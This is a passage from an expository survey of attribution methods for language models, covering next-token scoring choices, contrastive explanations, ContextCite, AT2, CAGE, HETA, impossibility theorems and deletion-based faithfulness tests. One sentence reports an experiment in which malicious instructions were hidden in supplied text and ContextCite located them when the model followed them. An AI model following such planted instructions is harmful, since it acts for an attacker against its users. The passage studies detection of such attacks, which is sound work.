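|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Log-probability of "noir" | Nothing | "noir" | Prompt and prefix |
| Prompt only | Log-probability of "noir" | "Le chien est" | "noir" | Prompt |
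| Whole span | Summed log-probability of all four words | The generated words | "Le chien est noir" | Prompt |

Nguyen mainly warns against reading next-token scores as if they came from the prompt-only setting, a mistake he calls the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary of a report contains a false fact. A developer computes next-token scores for the false word, finds most of the attribution on the summary's preceding words, and concludes that the report had nothing to do with the error. The scores don't support that conclusion, because the preceding words may predict the false word well even if a misread sentence in the report supplied its content. The developer might then change how the model picks its tokens when the problem is a confusing passage in the report.

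### How much the choices matter

To measure this, Nguyen used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. He gave the model the first 120 questions from the validation set of Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, and let it write up to 16 tokens per answer. He then used Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline to explain the logit of each generated token.

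In the next-token setting, the generated prefix received 29% of the attribution, counting positive and negative scores alike. The question received 25%, and the system prompt, which holds standing instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that mark the chat format, much of it to the marker at the start of the text. The prefix's share probably depends on the length of the answers, since the prefix grows from zero tokens when the model generates the first token of an answer to fifteen when it generates the sixteenth.

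Nguyen then kept the prefix fixed so that it could not receive any attribution. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one, and about two of the top five tokens changed.

Changing the model score had a similar effect. The rankings of prompt tokens correlated at 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability.

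The last pair can differ because the probability p changes along the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline. Suppose the probability of the right token rises from 0.00001 at the baseline to 0.9 at the real input. When it reaches 0.01, log p has completed about 60% of its total rise, but p only about 1%. Scores for log p depend heavily on the part of the path where the right token is still very unlikely, while scores for p depend on the rest. The correlation of 0.47 therefore reflects the path as much as the choice of score, and other attribution methods could be less sensitive to that choice.

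The router causes a separate problem because the model's output can jump when it switches experts partway along the path. If a function equals 0 on the first half of the path and 1 on the second, its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. Integrated Gradients then gives an attribution of zero, even with more steps, although the output changed by 1.

Nguyen tested this on 60 of the questions. He measured the completeness error, which is the gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to, as a percentage of that change. When the router chose experts anew at every step, the median error was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When he froze the router's choices at those it made for the real input, the error fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Pilot runs on two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave large, erratic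 errors when the choices weren't frozen. However, scores computed with frozen choices describe a model that can't change experts, which matches the real one at the input but not necessarily elsewhere on the path.

Errors this large may also explain some of the differences between the rankings. If the scores miss about half of the change in the output, two runs that differ only in their number of steps might also rank the tokens differently.

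The rankings were still usually better than random ones. When Nguyen removed tokens in order of their scores, the logit fell faster than with random orders for 91% of the generated tokens. When he restored tokens in that order, the scores beat random orders for 78%. These results were only weakly correlated with the completeness error (−0.26 and −0.22). Beating a random order is a weak test, but it shows that scores can carry information even when they don't add up.

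Nguyen also tested Steerling-8B, the masked-diffusion model from Guide Labs. Its completeness error mostly shrank with more steps, reaching 13% at 2,048 steps for the version trained to follow instructions. Nguyen works at Guide Labs, although he notes that the paper's views are his own. He is careful not to claim that the company's model is better, and he compares only the shapes of the error curves because the two models differ in architecture, size and training data.

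He lists other limits too. All the results come from one attribution method, and the 29% figure is for short answers to factual questions. The contract also makes the choice of setting visible but doesn't tell a developer which one to choose.

### Why this word and not that one

Explaining a single generated token still mixes several decisions. GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", an example from *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022). Gradient times input usually gives the highest score to the last word before the prediction, here "from". That makes sense, because "from" calls for a verb ending in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so "from" doesn't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

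Yin and Neubig therefore explain the difference between the model's output for the chosen word and for an alternative, called the foil:

sᵢ = ∇ᵢ [f("barking") − f("crying")] · xᵢ

The word "dog" stands out when the foil is "crying", and "stop" stands out when it is "walking". The same adaptation applies to the gradient norm and to the removal of single tokens.

Using contrasts also removes one of the choices in Nguyen's list. The softmax divides every token's value by the same total, and that total cancels when you subtract one log-probability from another. The difference in log-probability between two tokens therefore equals the difference in their logits, so both give the same attribution scores.

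Even the log-probability of a single word is a contrast of a kind. If z_a is the logit of word a and p_b is the probability of word b, then

∇ log p_a = Σ_b p_b · (∇z_a − ∇z_b)

This is a weighted average of the contrasts between *a* and every word in the vocabulary, with more weight on likelier words. Choosing a foil replaces that average with the contrast between *a* and one other word.

Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself", where an earlier word determines which sentence is grammatical. On GPT-2 and the similar GPT-Neo, contrastive scores picked out that word more reliably than ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random numbers. The advantage was usually larger when the word was further from the one being predicted. The test assumes that the models rely on the earlier word, which is likely for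 simple agreement but not certain.

The benefit to people was small. Ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 guesses about which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with gradient times input and 65.6% with its contrastive version. When GPT-2 had picked the wrong word, they were right only 52% of the time with contrastive explanations, barely better than chance.

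Someone also has to choose the foil, the token to contrast with the one the model produced. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), which studies failures on realistic benchmarks, starts at the position where the answer went wrong and searches the model's ten most likely tokens for one that would have led to a better answer. If none would, the researchers search the ten most likely tokens of a stronger model from the same family, and if that fails too, they pick a word by hand. This suits errors that depend on one word. When an answer goes wrong gradually over a paragraph, it is much less clear where to place the contrast.

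### Four methods for generated text

ContextCite, AT2, CAGE and HETA all produce scores for generated text, but their designers had different uses in mind.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) aims to find the parts of a supplied text that caused a model to write a particular statement, as distinct from the parts that support the statement. If a model misreads a date in an article, the sentence containing that date caused the resulting claim, even though nothing in the article supports it.

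ContextCite works like LIME with sentences in place of words. It measures the probability of the original statement, keeping everything the model wrote before that statement fixed, and fits a linear model that pushes most of the attribution scores to zero. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. With fewer runs than scores to estimate, the method relies on only a few sentences mattering, which was usually the case in the summaries and answers examined.

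Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid malicious instructions in the text. When the model followed these instructions, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95% of the time. This is a favourable case for attribution because one passage has a very large effect.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods fail when the supplied text overlaps with what the model learned in training. If an article mentions that Paris is the capital of France, deleting that sentence hardly changes the model's answer to a question about the capital. A score near zero could then mean that the model didn't use the sentence, or that it used the sentence but would have given the same answer without it.

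AT2 addresses the same problem as ContextCite with less computation, by using attention weights to predict the effect of removals. On Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new linear model to many removals for each answer, even when they had trained it on general instructions rather than the task at hand.

They also used AT2 on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, to find which of the model's intermediate "thoughts" influenced its final response. High scores on generated text are not a fallacy here, because the user is asking about that text. However, the scores don't identify where the thoughts came from.

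Walker and Ewetz (2025) argue in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* that most methods add up the prompt's direct effects on the answer and ignore effects that pass through earlier generated text. CAGE is meant to include those indirect effects. It takes any method that can score a single prediction and applies it to each generated sentence in turn. It then sets negative scores to zero, rescales the rest to add up to 1, and passes the influence of generated sentences back to the prompt.

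Suppose a maths answer gets 0.2 of its influence directly from prompt sentence A and 0.8 from an intermediate step. That step gets 0.5 of its influence from A and 0.5 from prompt sentence B. CAGE gives A a score of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 and B a score of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Counting only direct effects would give B a score of 0. The same calculation would credit "French" for "noir".

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE with five underlying methods on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test used maths problems padded with the filler "Unrelated sentence." They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the attribution was between half and one and a half times an equal share. CAGE covered more relevant sentences than direct scoring in 17 of 20 comparisons. It also did better in all 80 deletion tests in the paper's main tables. These tests remove prompt sentences in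 order of their scores and track the probability of the original output.

The deletion results are stronger evidence than the coverage results, because the coverage measure rewards scores that are spread evenly over the relevant sentences, and passing influence through several steps tends to even out scores anyway. One drawback of CAGE's rescaling is that the prompt's shares always add up to 1, even if the model answered from memory, whereas ContextCite can give every sentence a score near zero. Another is that it removes negative scores, so a sentence that made the answer less likely looks the same as one that had no effect.

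HETA, which combines attention, second derivatives and masking, explains each token using all the tokens before it. Pramanik and colleagues tested it on text in which unrelated sentences separate linked words such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". They report a score of 9.9 for HETA on Llama-3.1-70B, against 1.55 for the next best method. The measure, Soft-NC, tracks how the model's predictions shift when the input is perturbed according to the attribution scores. HETA's formula includes the shift that masking a token causes, so the test partly rewards HETA for an effect already built into its scores. In their other test, with the mixed story and science paragraphs, they explain only the first token of each answer. No generated text comes before that token, so the test can't show how well HETA handles a generated prefix.

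### Why the published scores don't compare

| Method | What it explains | What receives scores | Earlier generated text | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | A statement | Usually sentences of the supplied text | Stays fixed | Fall in log-probability after removing the top 1, 3 or 5 parts (higher is better); rank correlation with the effects of random removals (higher) |
| AT2 | A statement or final response | Tokens or sentences of the supplied text or of the thoughts | Stays fixed, apart from thoughts under study | Fall in log-probability after removing the top 5 parts (higher); the same rank correlation (higher) |
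| CAGE | One or more generated sentences | Prompt sentences | Passes its influence back to the prompt | Area under the deletion curve (lower); coverage (higher) |
| HETA | One token | All earlier tokens | Receives scores | Soft-NC and a related measure (higher); attribution on relevant minus irrelevant text (higher) |

Ranking these results in a single table would mean very little. Removing five sentences takes out far more text than removing five tokens. The log-probability of a statement is a sum over its tokens, so it can fall further for a long statement than for a short one even if the effect per token is the same. The removal methods also differ, since ContextCite deletes text, AT2 blocks attention to it, and the CAGE tests overwrite it with end-of-text markers.

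Pramanik and colleagues compared ContextCite with HETA on their mixed paragraphs, where ContextCite scored between −0.09 and −0.18, far below HETA. In its own paper, ContextCite matched or beat every method it was compared with. The two findings are compatible because ContextCite's designers built it mainly to score sentences, while the mixed paragraphs test individual words.

Nguyen argues that methods like these often don't compete. He is right about ContextCite and HETA, but ContextCite and AT2 do compete, and the AT2 experiments compare them on the same models and data. Walker and Ewetz compare CAGE only with direct scoring and deliberately leave out ContextCite and AT2, so a developer can't tell from their results which of the three to prefer. A developer could also use CAGE and HETA together, since CAGE accepts any method that scores a single prediction.

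### Tokens, sentences or documents

Prompts now often contain whole reports or many search results, and someone has to decide how finely to divide them. For a prompt with 20 documents totaling 500 sentences and 15,000 tokens, removing one unit at a time takes 21 runs for documents, 501 for sentences and 15,001 for tokens. Long texts can also be difficult for methods that don't remove units. Pramanik and colleagues list them among HETA's weaknesses. By default, they estimate its second derivatives within windows of 512 tokens, and on the 70-billion-parameter model they do so only for the last six layers.

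Scoring larger units takes less computation and gives results that are easier to read, but a high score for a document doesn't show which of its sentences mattered. Sentences also depend on each other. If the one that introduces a minister is removed, "She resigned a year later" no longer identifies who resigned. And if three search results give the same date, removing any one of them may change nothing, just as removing only "awful" changed nothing while "dreadful" was still there.

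Adding up token scores to get sentence scores favours long sentences. Forty tokens with a score of 0.01 each add up to 0.4, while five tokens with 0.05 each add up to 0.25. Averaging has the opposite fault, because filler words lower the score of a sentence that contains one decisive word.

Sentences are also a natural unit when a commercial model returns only text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on a model's prompts and responses. The network then scores prompt sentences without querying the model again. Training takes 20,000 queries, while the paper's sentence-level version of LIME needs 1,000 for each prompt, so the network uses fewer queries in total after 20 prompts.

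The scores are checked by giving the model only the selected sentences, then only the remaining ones, and comparing how much of the original statement survives. A larger gap is better. Survival is measured in three ways. In the first two, the model writes a new text, which is checked either for whether it implies the original statement or for how similar its closest sentence is to that statement. The third recalculates the probability of the original statement without generating new text. The table shows the gaps for Llama-3.1-8B on short biographies.

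| Method | New text implies the statement | Similarity of new text | Probability of original statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |

String matching looks for similar wording in the prompt and the response without running the model. It ranks last on the first measure and first on the third. If the sentence a model copied from is removed, the model may still express the same fact in other words, so the new text implies the original statement even though the exact original wording has become much less likely. The first measure is relevant to someone checking facts, and the third to someone tracing copied text.

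## What attribution scores provably cannot tell you

A better baseline or a more careful way of removing words can repair some of the faults described so far. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit that no such repair removes. For some ordinary questions about a model, scores from any method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can be no better than random guessing.

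The theorem concerns how the model's output would change if one feature changed a little. A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether a slightly higher salary would have helped. Researchers call this problem recourse. A developer may want to know whether a classifier responds to a spurious feature at all. Attribution scores don't directly show either of these things, so people infer them from the scores. If salary has a large positive score, they assume that a higher salary would raise the output.

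### Better than guessing?

Bilodeau and colleagues treat that inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, for example that a slightly higher salary raises the output and that it lowers the output. A test is any rule that uses the attribution scores to choose one of the two hypotheses. Its sensitivity is the probability that it chooses "raises" when that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it chooses "lowers" when that is true. Each is calculated for the model on which the rule does worst.

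Someone who ignores the scores and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Whatever percentage a guesser picks, the two add up to 1. The theorem is that for a complete and linear method, every possible rule satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no rule, however clever, is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof needs two assumptions. First, the baseline must lie at least partly outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the models must be flexible enough to bend between that range and the baseline. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces are flexible enough, and ReLU networks compute functions of this kind. If every model were a single straight line, the second assumption would fail and the scores would be informative, because a score of 1 over a distance of 5 would mean a slope of 0.2 everywhere.

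### Three curves with the same score

A graph plots the model's output against one feature. The feature's value is 0 for the baseline and 5 for the applicant, who wants to know how the output changes between 4 and 6.

Model A is flat until 4 and then climbs. Model B climbs early, reaches its peak at 4 and then falls. Model C climbs until 4 and then stays flat.

| Model | Output at 0 (baseline) | Output at 4 | Output at 5 (applicant) | Output at 6 | Attribution score |
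|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0, which is 1 for all three models. Integrated Gradients computes this score by averaging the slope between 0 and 5 and multiplying by the distance, 5. A has a slope of 0 for the first four fifths of the way and 1 for the last fifth, while B has slopes of 0.5 and −1 over the same intervals. Both average 0.2, so both score 1. An applicant who takes the score to mean "more would help" is right about A but wrong about B, where more would lower the output, and C, where more would have no effect.

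To prove the theorem, suppose a rule returns the verdict "raises" with probability q when the score is 1. It is then right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so its sensitivity is at most q and its specificity is at most 1 − q. Their sum therefore can't exceed 1.

Curves A and B differ near the applicant, and they differ again between 0 and 4 by just enough to cancel the first difference. With many features, completeness fixes only the total of the scores. But SHAP and Integrated Gradients are also linear, so if a model adds up a separate curve for each feature, they score each feature by how far its own curve rises from the baseline to the input. Replacing curve A with curve B for one feature therefore leaves every score unchanged.

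A score of 0 can also mislead. A model's output could fall from 0 to −1 as a feature's value increases from 0 to 4, then rise through 0 at 5 to reach 1 at 6. The feature's score would be 0, so a developer looking for spurious features would rule it out, even though the output responds strongly to it.

The plain gradient gets all three models right. At 5 it is 1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for C. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because it isn't complete, and the most local version of the user's question is a question about the slope. But if a model's output rises until 5.1 and then drops, the gradient at 5 gives the wrong answer about a step of 0.5, because the slope changes within that step. The gradient also isn't the better method in general. It failed in the earlier saturation example, where the question was how the output came to differ from its value on the baseline, which complete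 scores do address.

All of this concerns the worst case over models, and training may never produce anything like curve B. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks and used attribution scores to answer questions about recourse and spurious features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients often did little better than guessing. This is more worrying than the theorem alone because nobody designed those networks to produce misleading scores.

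### From curves to words

The theorem assumes that features can change by small amounts, but words can't. A review either contains "awful" or it doesn't. The closest equivalent to a small change is deleting one word or swapping it for another, and the two cases have different results.

The theorem does not apply to deleting the only word in a text. The baseline is the empty text, which is also what remains after the deletion, so the first assumption fails. In this case, the score f(x) − f(b) is exactly what the user wants to know.

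The problem can recur even when a review has only two meaningful words, such as "great" and "superb". Model A gives the review a positivity score of 1 for either word alone and 2 for both. Model B gives 3 for either word alone but only 2 for both, perhaps because gushing reviews in its training data were often sarcastic. Both models give 0 when neither word is there.

In model A, "great" and "superb" each raise the output by 1 regardless of the order in which they are added, so each has a Shapley value of 1. In model B, the first word added raises the output by 3 and the second lowers it by 1, so each word's average over the two orders is also 1. The scores are identical, but deleting "great" lowers model A's output from 2 to 1 and raises model B's from 2 to 3. A developer therefore cannot determine from the Shapley values alone whether deleting "great" will lower or raise the output.

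The claim about *every* complete and linear method doesn't carry over to deletion. One such method deletes "great" first and "superb" second, and scores each word by how much the model's output drops at that step. The scores are complete because the drops add up to the total, and they are linear. In model B, "great" gets 2 − 3 = −1, the true effect of deleting it. But "superb" gets 3 − 0 = 3, although deleting only "superb" would also raise the output by 1. A complete method can therefore give the correct deletion effect for one word picked in advance, but not for all words when their separate deletion effects, here −1 and −1, fail to add up to the total, here 2.

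Attribution scores are even less useful for predicting the effect of replacing a word. Suppose a developer wants to know what would happen if the review named another director instead of "eastwood". Many methods run the model only on versions of the review with words missing. Two models could agree on all of those versions, and so have the same attribution scores, but treat the other director's name in opposite ways. This argument doesn't assume completeness or linearity, so it also covers LIME and the removal of single tokens. Trained models tend to treat similar names similarly, so in practice the scores may offer a hint. The gradient loses most of its advantage here, because it describes a tiny change to the embedding of "eastwood", and the other name's embedding is some distance away.

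How much the deletion problem matters depends on interactions between words. Without them, a word's Shapley value equals the effect of deleting it. In model B the two words have an interaction of −4, which is large enough to reverse the sign of that effect. Language models certainly contain interactions, but the theorem doesn't show how often they are that strong.

Nguyen raises a different doubt about whether the theorem applies. Because of numerical error, the computed Integrated Gradients scores on a mixture-of-experts model were far from adding up to the total, so the method wasn't complete there and fell outside the theorem. He is right, but a developer still can't infer the model's slope at the input from those scores. The software adds up gradients at m points along the path. If one model has a slope of 1 at the input and another has −1, the slopes at the other points can make up the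 difference, so that the two sums are equal.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the exact task, then running the model on the inputs it concerns. To find out whether a higher salary would help, the lender can run the model with salary set to 5.25, 5.5, 5.75 and 6. If the output can't change by more than L per unit of salary and the runs are spaced h apart, the output at any salary between two runs is within L·h/2 of the output at the nearest run.

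In text, the possible changes are often few enough to list. A developer who suspects that the name "eastwood" affects a model's predictions can swap in 20 other names in each of 200 reviews, which takes 4,200 runs including the originals. Kernel SHAP would take 200,000 runs with 1,000 altered copies per review, and if it replaces the removed words with mask tokens, none of those copies has another director's name in place of "eastwood".

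Checking every combination takes many queries when many features may change together. Ten words with five possible replacements each, plus the option of leaving a word alone, make 6¹⁰ texts, about 60 million. Developers can also only use queries to test what they already suspect. Attribution scores can suggest what to test, as they did with "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, and the developer can then check each suggestion by changing the word. But a scan for high scores will miss shortcuts like the last curve, which had a score of 0.

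Another way to follow the advice is to train the attribution scores for the task. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does this for the internal parts of language models, such as attention heads and neurons, more than for input words. Each part starts with a score of 0. At every training step, the algorithm picks a random number k and largely preserves the k parts with the highest scores. It replaces most of the activity in the other parts with their activity on a contrasting input, then adjusts the scores so that the model still favors its original answer. On a public benchmark for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task, this method scored 5.6, and the runner-up scored 1.95.

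Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem doesn't apply to their method. The first is that adding a constant to all their scores changes nothing, so completeness has no meaning for those scores. This reason isn't enough by itself, because if two models have identical SHAP scores, any ranking computed from those scores is identical too. The second reason, which they consider more important, is that they optimise the task directly. The benchmark measures nearly the same thing that the method trains on, so the method's large lead is stronger evidence of how well direct optimisation works on this task than of how the scores would do on another.

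### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem shows that scores with both completeness and linearity are not guaranteed to reveal how a model behaves near an input. Some later papers misstate this result. *The Attribution Impossibility*, for example, describes it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that no method can satisfy completeness and linearity while also giving 0 to features that a model ignores and satisfying a strengthened form of symmetry. With ordinary symmetry, the four axioms are compatible, since Shapley values satisfy all of them.

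*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) makes a subtler mistake by reducing the theorem to the unsurprising point that a linear model can't capture a very non-linear one. In the theorem, linearity is a property of the scores and doesn't require approximating the model with a linear one. The paper also says that Bilodeau and colleagues don't clearly suggest what to do next, although their abstract recommends running the model repeatedly.

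### Equally good models with different rankings

Curves A and B are models that behave differently but get the same score. Retraining produces the reverse problem, in which models perform about equally well but get different scores. Two runs of the same training code on the same data can differ because they start from different random weights or see the examples in a different order. If "awful" and "dreadful" nearly always appear in the same reviews, the model from one run might rely on the first word and the model from the next run on the second.

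In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the independent researchers Drake Caraker, Bryan Arnold and David Rhoads turn this into a theorem about rankings of features. They ask for three properties:

- **Faithful:** one feature ranks above another whenever the model's attribution scores put it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every retrained copy of the model.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

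Here, "complete" does not mean that the scores add up to a total. "Faithful" means true to the attribution scores, which may themselves be a poor account of what the model did.

No ranking can be complete, stable and faithful if "awful" has the higher score in one copy of the model and "dreadful" has the higher score in another. A complete ranking must put one of the two words first, say "awful". A stable ranking must keep that order for the second copy, but a ranking that is faithful to the second copy must put "dreadful" first. The same argument works if the ranking puts "dreadful" first.

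The researchers also proved this in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The proof is four lines long, and its correctness was never much in doubt. The result's importance depends on how often its premise holds, which is that retrained copies disagree about a pair of features. If two features are perfectly interchangeable in the data and the training procedure favours neither, each should rank higher in half of the runs, leaving exact ties aside. But few real features are perfectly interchangeable, and the paper's title and summary make the result sound as if correlation alone were enough for it to apply.

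Feature rankings flip between models when features are both correlated and about equally important. In one experiment, researchers trained 50 tree-based models on measurements of breast tumours and ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP values. Two measures of tumour size, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair with a correlation of 0.82 flipped only 2% of the time, because one feature was clearly more useful than the other. On a set of real consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

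That combination is common in tabular data. Of 77 public datasets, 68% had at least one pair of correlated features whose order differed in more than 10% of 20 retrained models. In a simulated lending system with several overlapping kinds of income, the main reason given to 43% of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models the lender used.

Neural networks did worse than trees on the tumour data, with 87% of feature pairs unstable across 20 small networks. The networks' scores came from Kernel SHAP, which is itself noisy, so the researchers also ran it 20 times on a single network with different background samples. Only 11% of pairs were unstable in that test, which leaves retraining as the main cause. *Signal or noise?* found a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Networks trained with different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between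 their attributions averaged only 0.52.

### Retrained language models

There is much less evidence for text. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 tree-based models on newsgroup posts, using the frequencies of 1,000 words as features. The top-scoring word was unstable in 60% of posts, but only two pairs of words passed the 10% threshold in the overall ranking, and most words were almost independent. So correlation between words probably isn't the main reason the top word changes. Close scores within a short post could cause the change without any correlation.

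The language model experiment used the average attention that each token in DistilBERT receives as the attribution score. In the test with oversized random noise described earlier, 88% of neighbouring token pairs were unstable. After fine-tuning with five different seeds on 2,000 examples from a sentiment dataset, 14.5% of pairs were unstable, although the correlation between the full rankings was 0.96, which most people would call stable. With only five copies and a threshold of 10%, a pair counts as unstable if even one copy orders it differently from the others.

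"Not" and "bad" were among the pairs that changed places, and a developer may well want to know which of the two the model relied on. Training for three passes over the data instead of one also left 14.5% of pairs unstable, which the researchers take as a sign that correlated tokens are the cause. They don't report how strongly the tokens were correlated, so this explanation remains a guess. They also point out that attention weights aren't SHAP values and call the result suggestive, not an extension of the theorem. All five copies started from the same pretrained weights, and copies pretrained separately might differ more.

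Whether any of this is a defect depends on what the ranking is for. If one copy of a classifier relies on "awful" and the next on "dreadful", accurate scores should differ between them, so a developer debugging one deployed model doesn't need scores that are stable across copies. But a researcher who wants to claim that sentiment classifiers of some type depend on a certain word can't support that claim with one trained copy.

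For claims about the whole training procedure, Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the scores over at least 25 retrained models and reporting near-equal features as ties. On artificial data, this brought the flip rate below 1%. On the tumour data, the most unstable pair still flipped 30% of the time with averages of 25 models. It did not flip with averages of 50, but the researchers had only 50 models, so they had no second average to compare with the first.

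Training 25 copies is feasible for a small classifier but not for a large model trained from scratch. Averaging scores across the copies can also hide what someone debugging the deployed copy is looking for. If "eastwood" scores 1 in the deployed copy and 0 in the other 24, the average is 0.04.

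## Faithfulness and the deletion tests that measure it

A developer with conflicting sets of attribution scores wants to know which set best matches what the model did. Researchers call this match faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They warn against confusing the two with the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. The worst case may be an explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the model's reasoning.

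Nobody has a record of a model's reasoning to compare the scores with, so researchers test other things instead. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind those tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about both, so its explanations should be similar too.
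- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

Small models are enough to cast doubt on two assumptions about faithfulness. The first is that models with the same predictions reason in the same way. For any real review, the formulas a + d − ad and a + d − a²d give the same score, but their gradients differ. Under this assumption, the gradient method would be unfaithful, even though it describes each formula correctly. The second assumption, that each word contributes independently to the output, fails whenever words interact, as "not" and "bad" do. Deletion tests still rely on it when they remove the highest-scored words and count a large change in the output as success. The output may not change if another word has the same effect as the missing ones.

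Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as yes or no, because an explanation simplifies, and a critic can always find an input where it differs from what the model did. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given kind of input. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering. The tests below return numbers, but a developer can't tell from a score of 0.3 alone whether a method is faithful enough for the task.

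### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The two best-known deletion tests come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets. Let R be the k tokens with the highest attribution scores, and let f be the probability the model assigns to the class it predicted for the full text.

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence without the tokens in R. Low sufficiency is also good, because it means those tokens alone keep the model nearly as confident as before. Both scores can be negative, and a negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly explained its prediction.

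The result depends on k. One option is to set k to the number of tokens that people highlighted, on average, in the same dataset. The other is to remove more and more tokens and average over the resulting curve, an idea from earlier work on images:

(1 / (|B| + 1)) · Σₖ [ f(x) − f(x without Rₖ) ], for k = 0 to |B|

Here B is the set of cut-offs (the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens). R₀ is empty, so the first term is zero. Sufficiency has the same kind of curve.

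DeYoung and colleagues used these averages to compare three kinds of scores on BERT-based models, with random scores for reference. The table gives the results for film reviews and for sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence implies the other.

| Scores | Film reviews, comprehensiveness | Film reviews, sufficiency | Sentence pairs, comprehensiveness | Sentence pairs, sufficiency |
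|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is essential for interpreting the others. On the sentence pairs, a sufficiency of 0.472 is slightly better than the score for random words, though it is much worse than the scores on the film reviews. Attention scores better than random words on comprehensiveness for the same pairs, but worse on sufficiency.

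LIME comes first in all four columns, but this is less impressive than it seems because LIME, like the tests, runs the model on texts with words missing. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the full text, which neither test makes. DeYoung and colleagues don't claim that these are the best possible measures, and they call the table on their website a "results board" to avoid favouring any one measure.

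### Each test has its own idea of importance

The small classifier that adds 1 for "awful" or "dreadful" (or both) and 0.4 for "slow" shows that the word that scores best can depend on the test. In a review with all three words and a cut-off of one token, removing "slow" lowers the model's score by 0.4 and removing "awful" leaves it unchanged, so "slow" scores better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only "slow" lowers the score by 1.0, while keeping only "awful" lowers it by 0.4, so "awful" scores better on sufficiency.

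Averaging over cut-offs doesn't settle the matter. The table follows three rankings through cut-offs of one, two and three tokens.

| Ranking | Fall after removing the top 1, 2, 3 | Average (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only the top 1, 2, 3 | Average (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, awful, dreadful | 0.4, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.73 | 1.0, 0, 0 | 0.33 |
| awful, dreadful, slow | 0, 1.0, 1.4 | 0.80 | 0.4, 0.4, 0 | 0.27 |
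| awful, slow, dreadful | 0, 0.4, 1.4 | 0.60 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.13 |

Removing "slow" has the largest effect of any single word, but the ranking that starts with it doesn't have the best average score, because removing "awful" and "dreadful" together has a large effect. The ranking that scores best on sufficiency scores worst on comprehensiveness. It puts "slow" second because "dreadful" adds nothing once "awful" is included.

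A third test, called infidelity, uses the scores themselves as well as their order. It removes random sets of words and checks whether the removed words' scores add up to the fall in the model's score:

infidelity = average of (sum of the removed words' scores − actual fall)²

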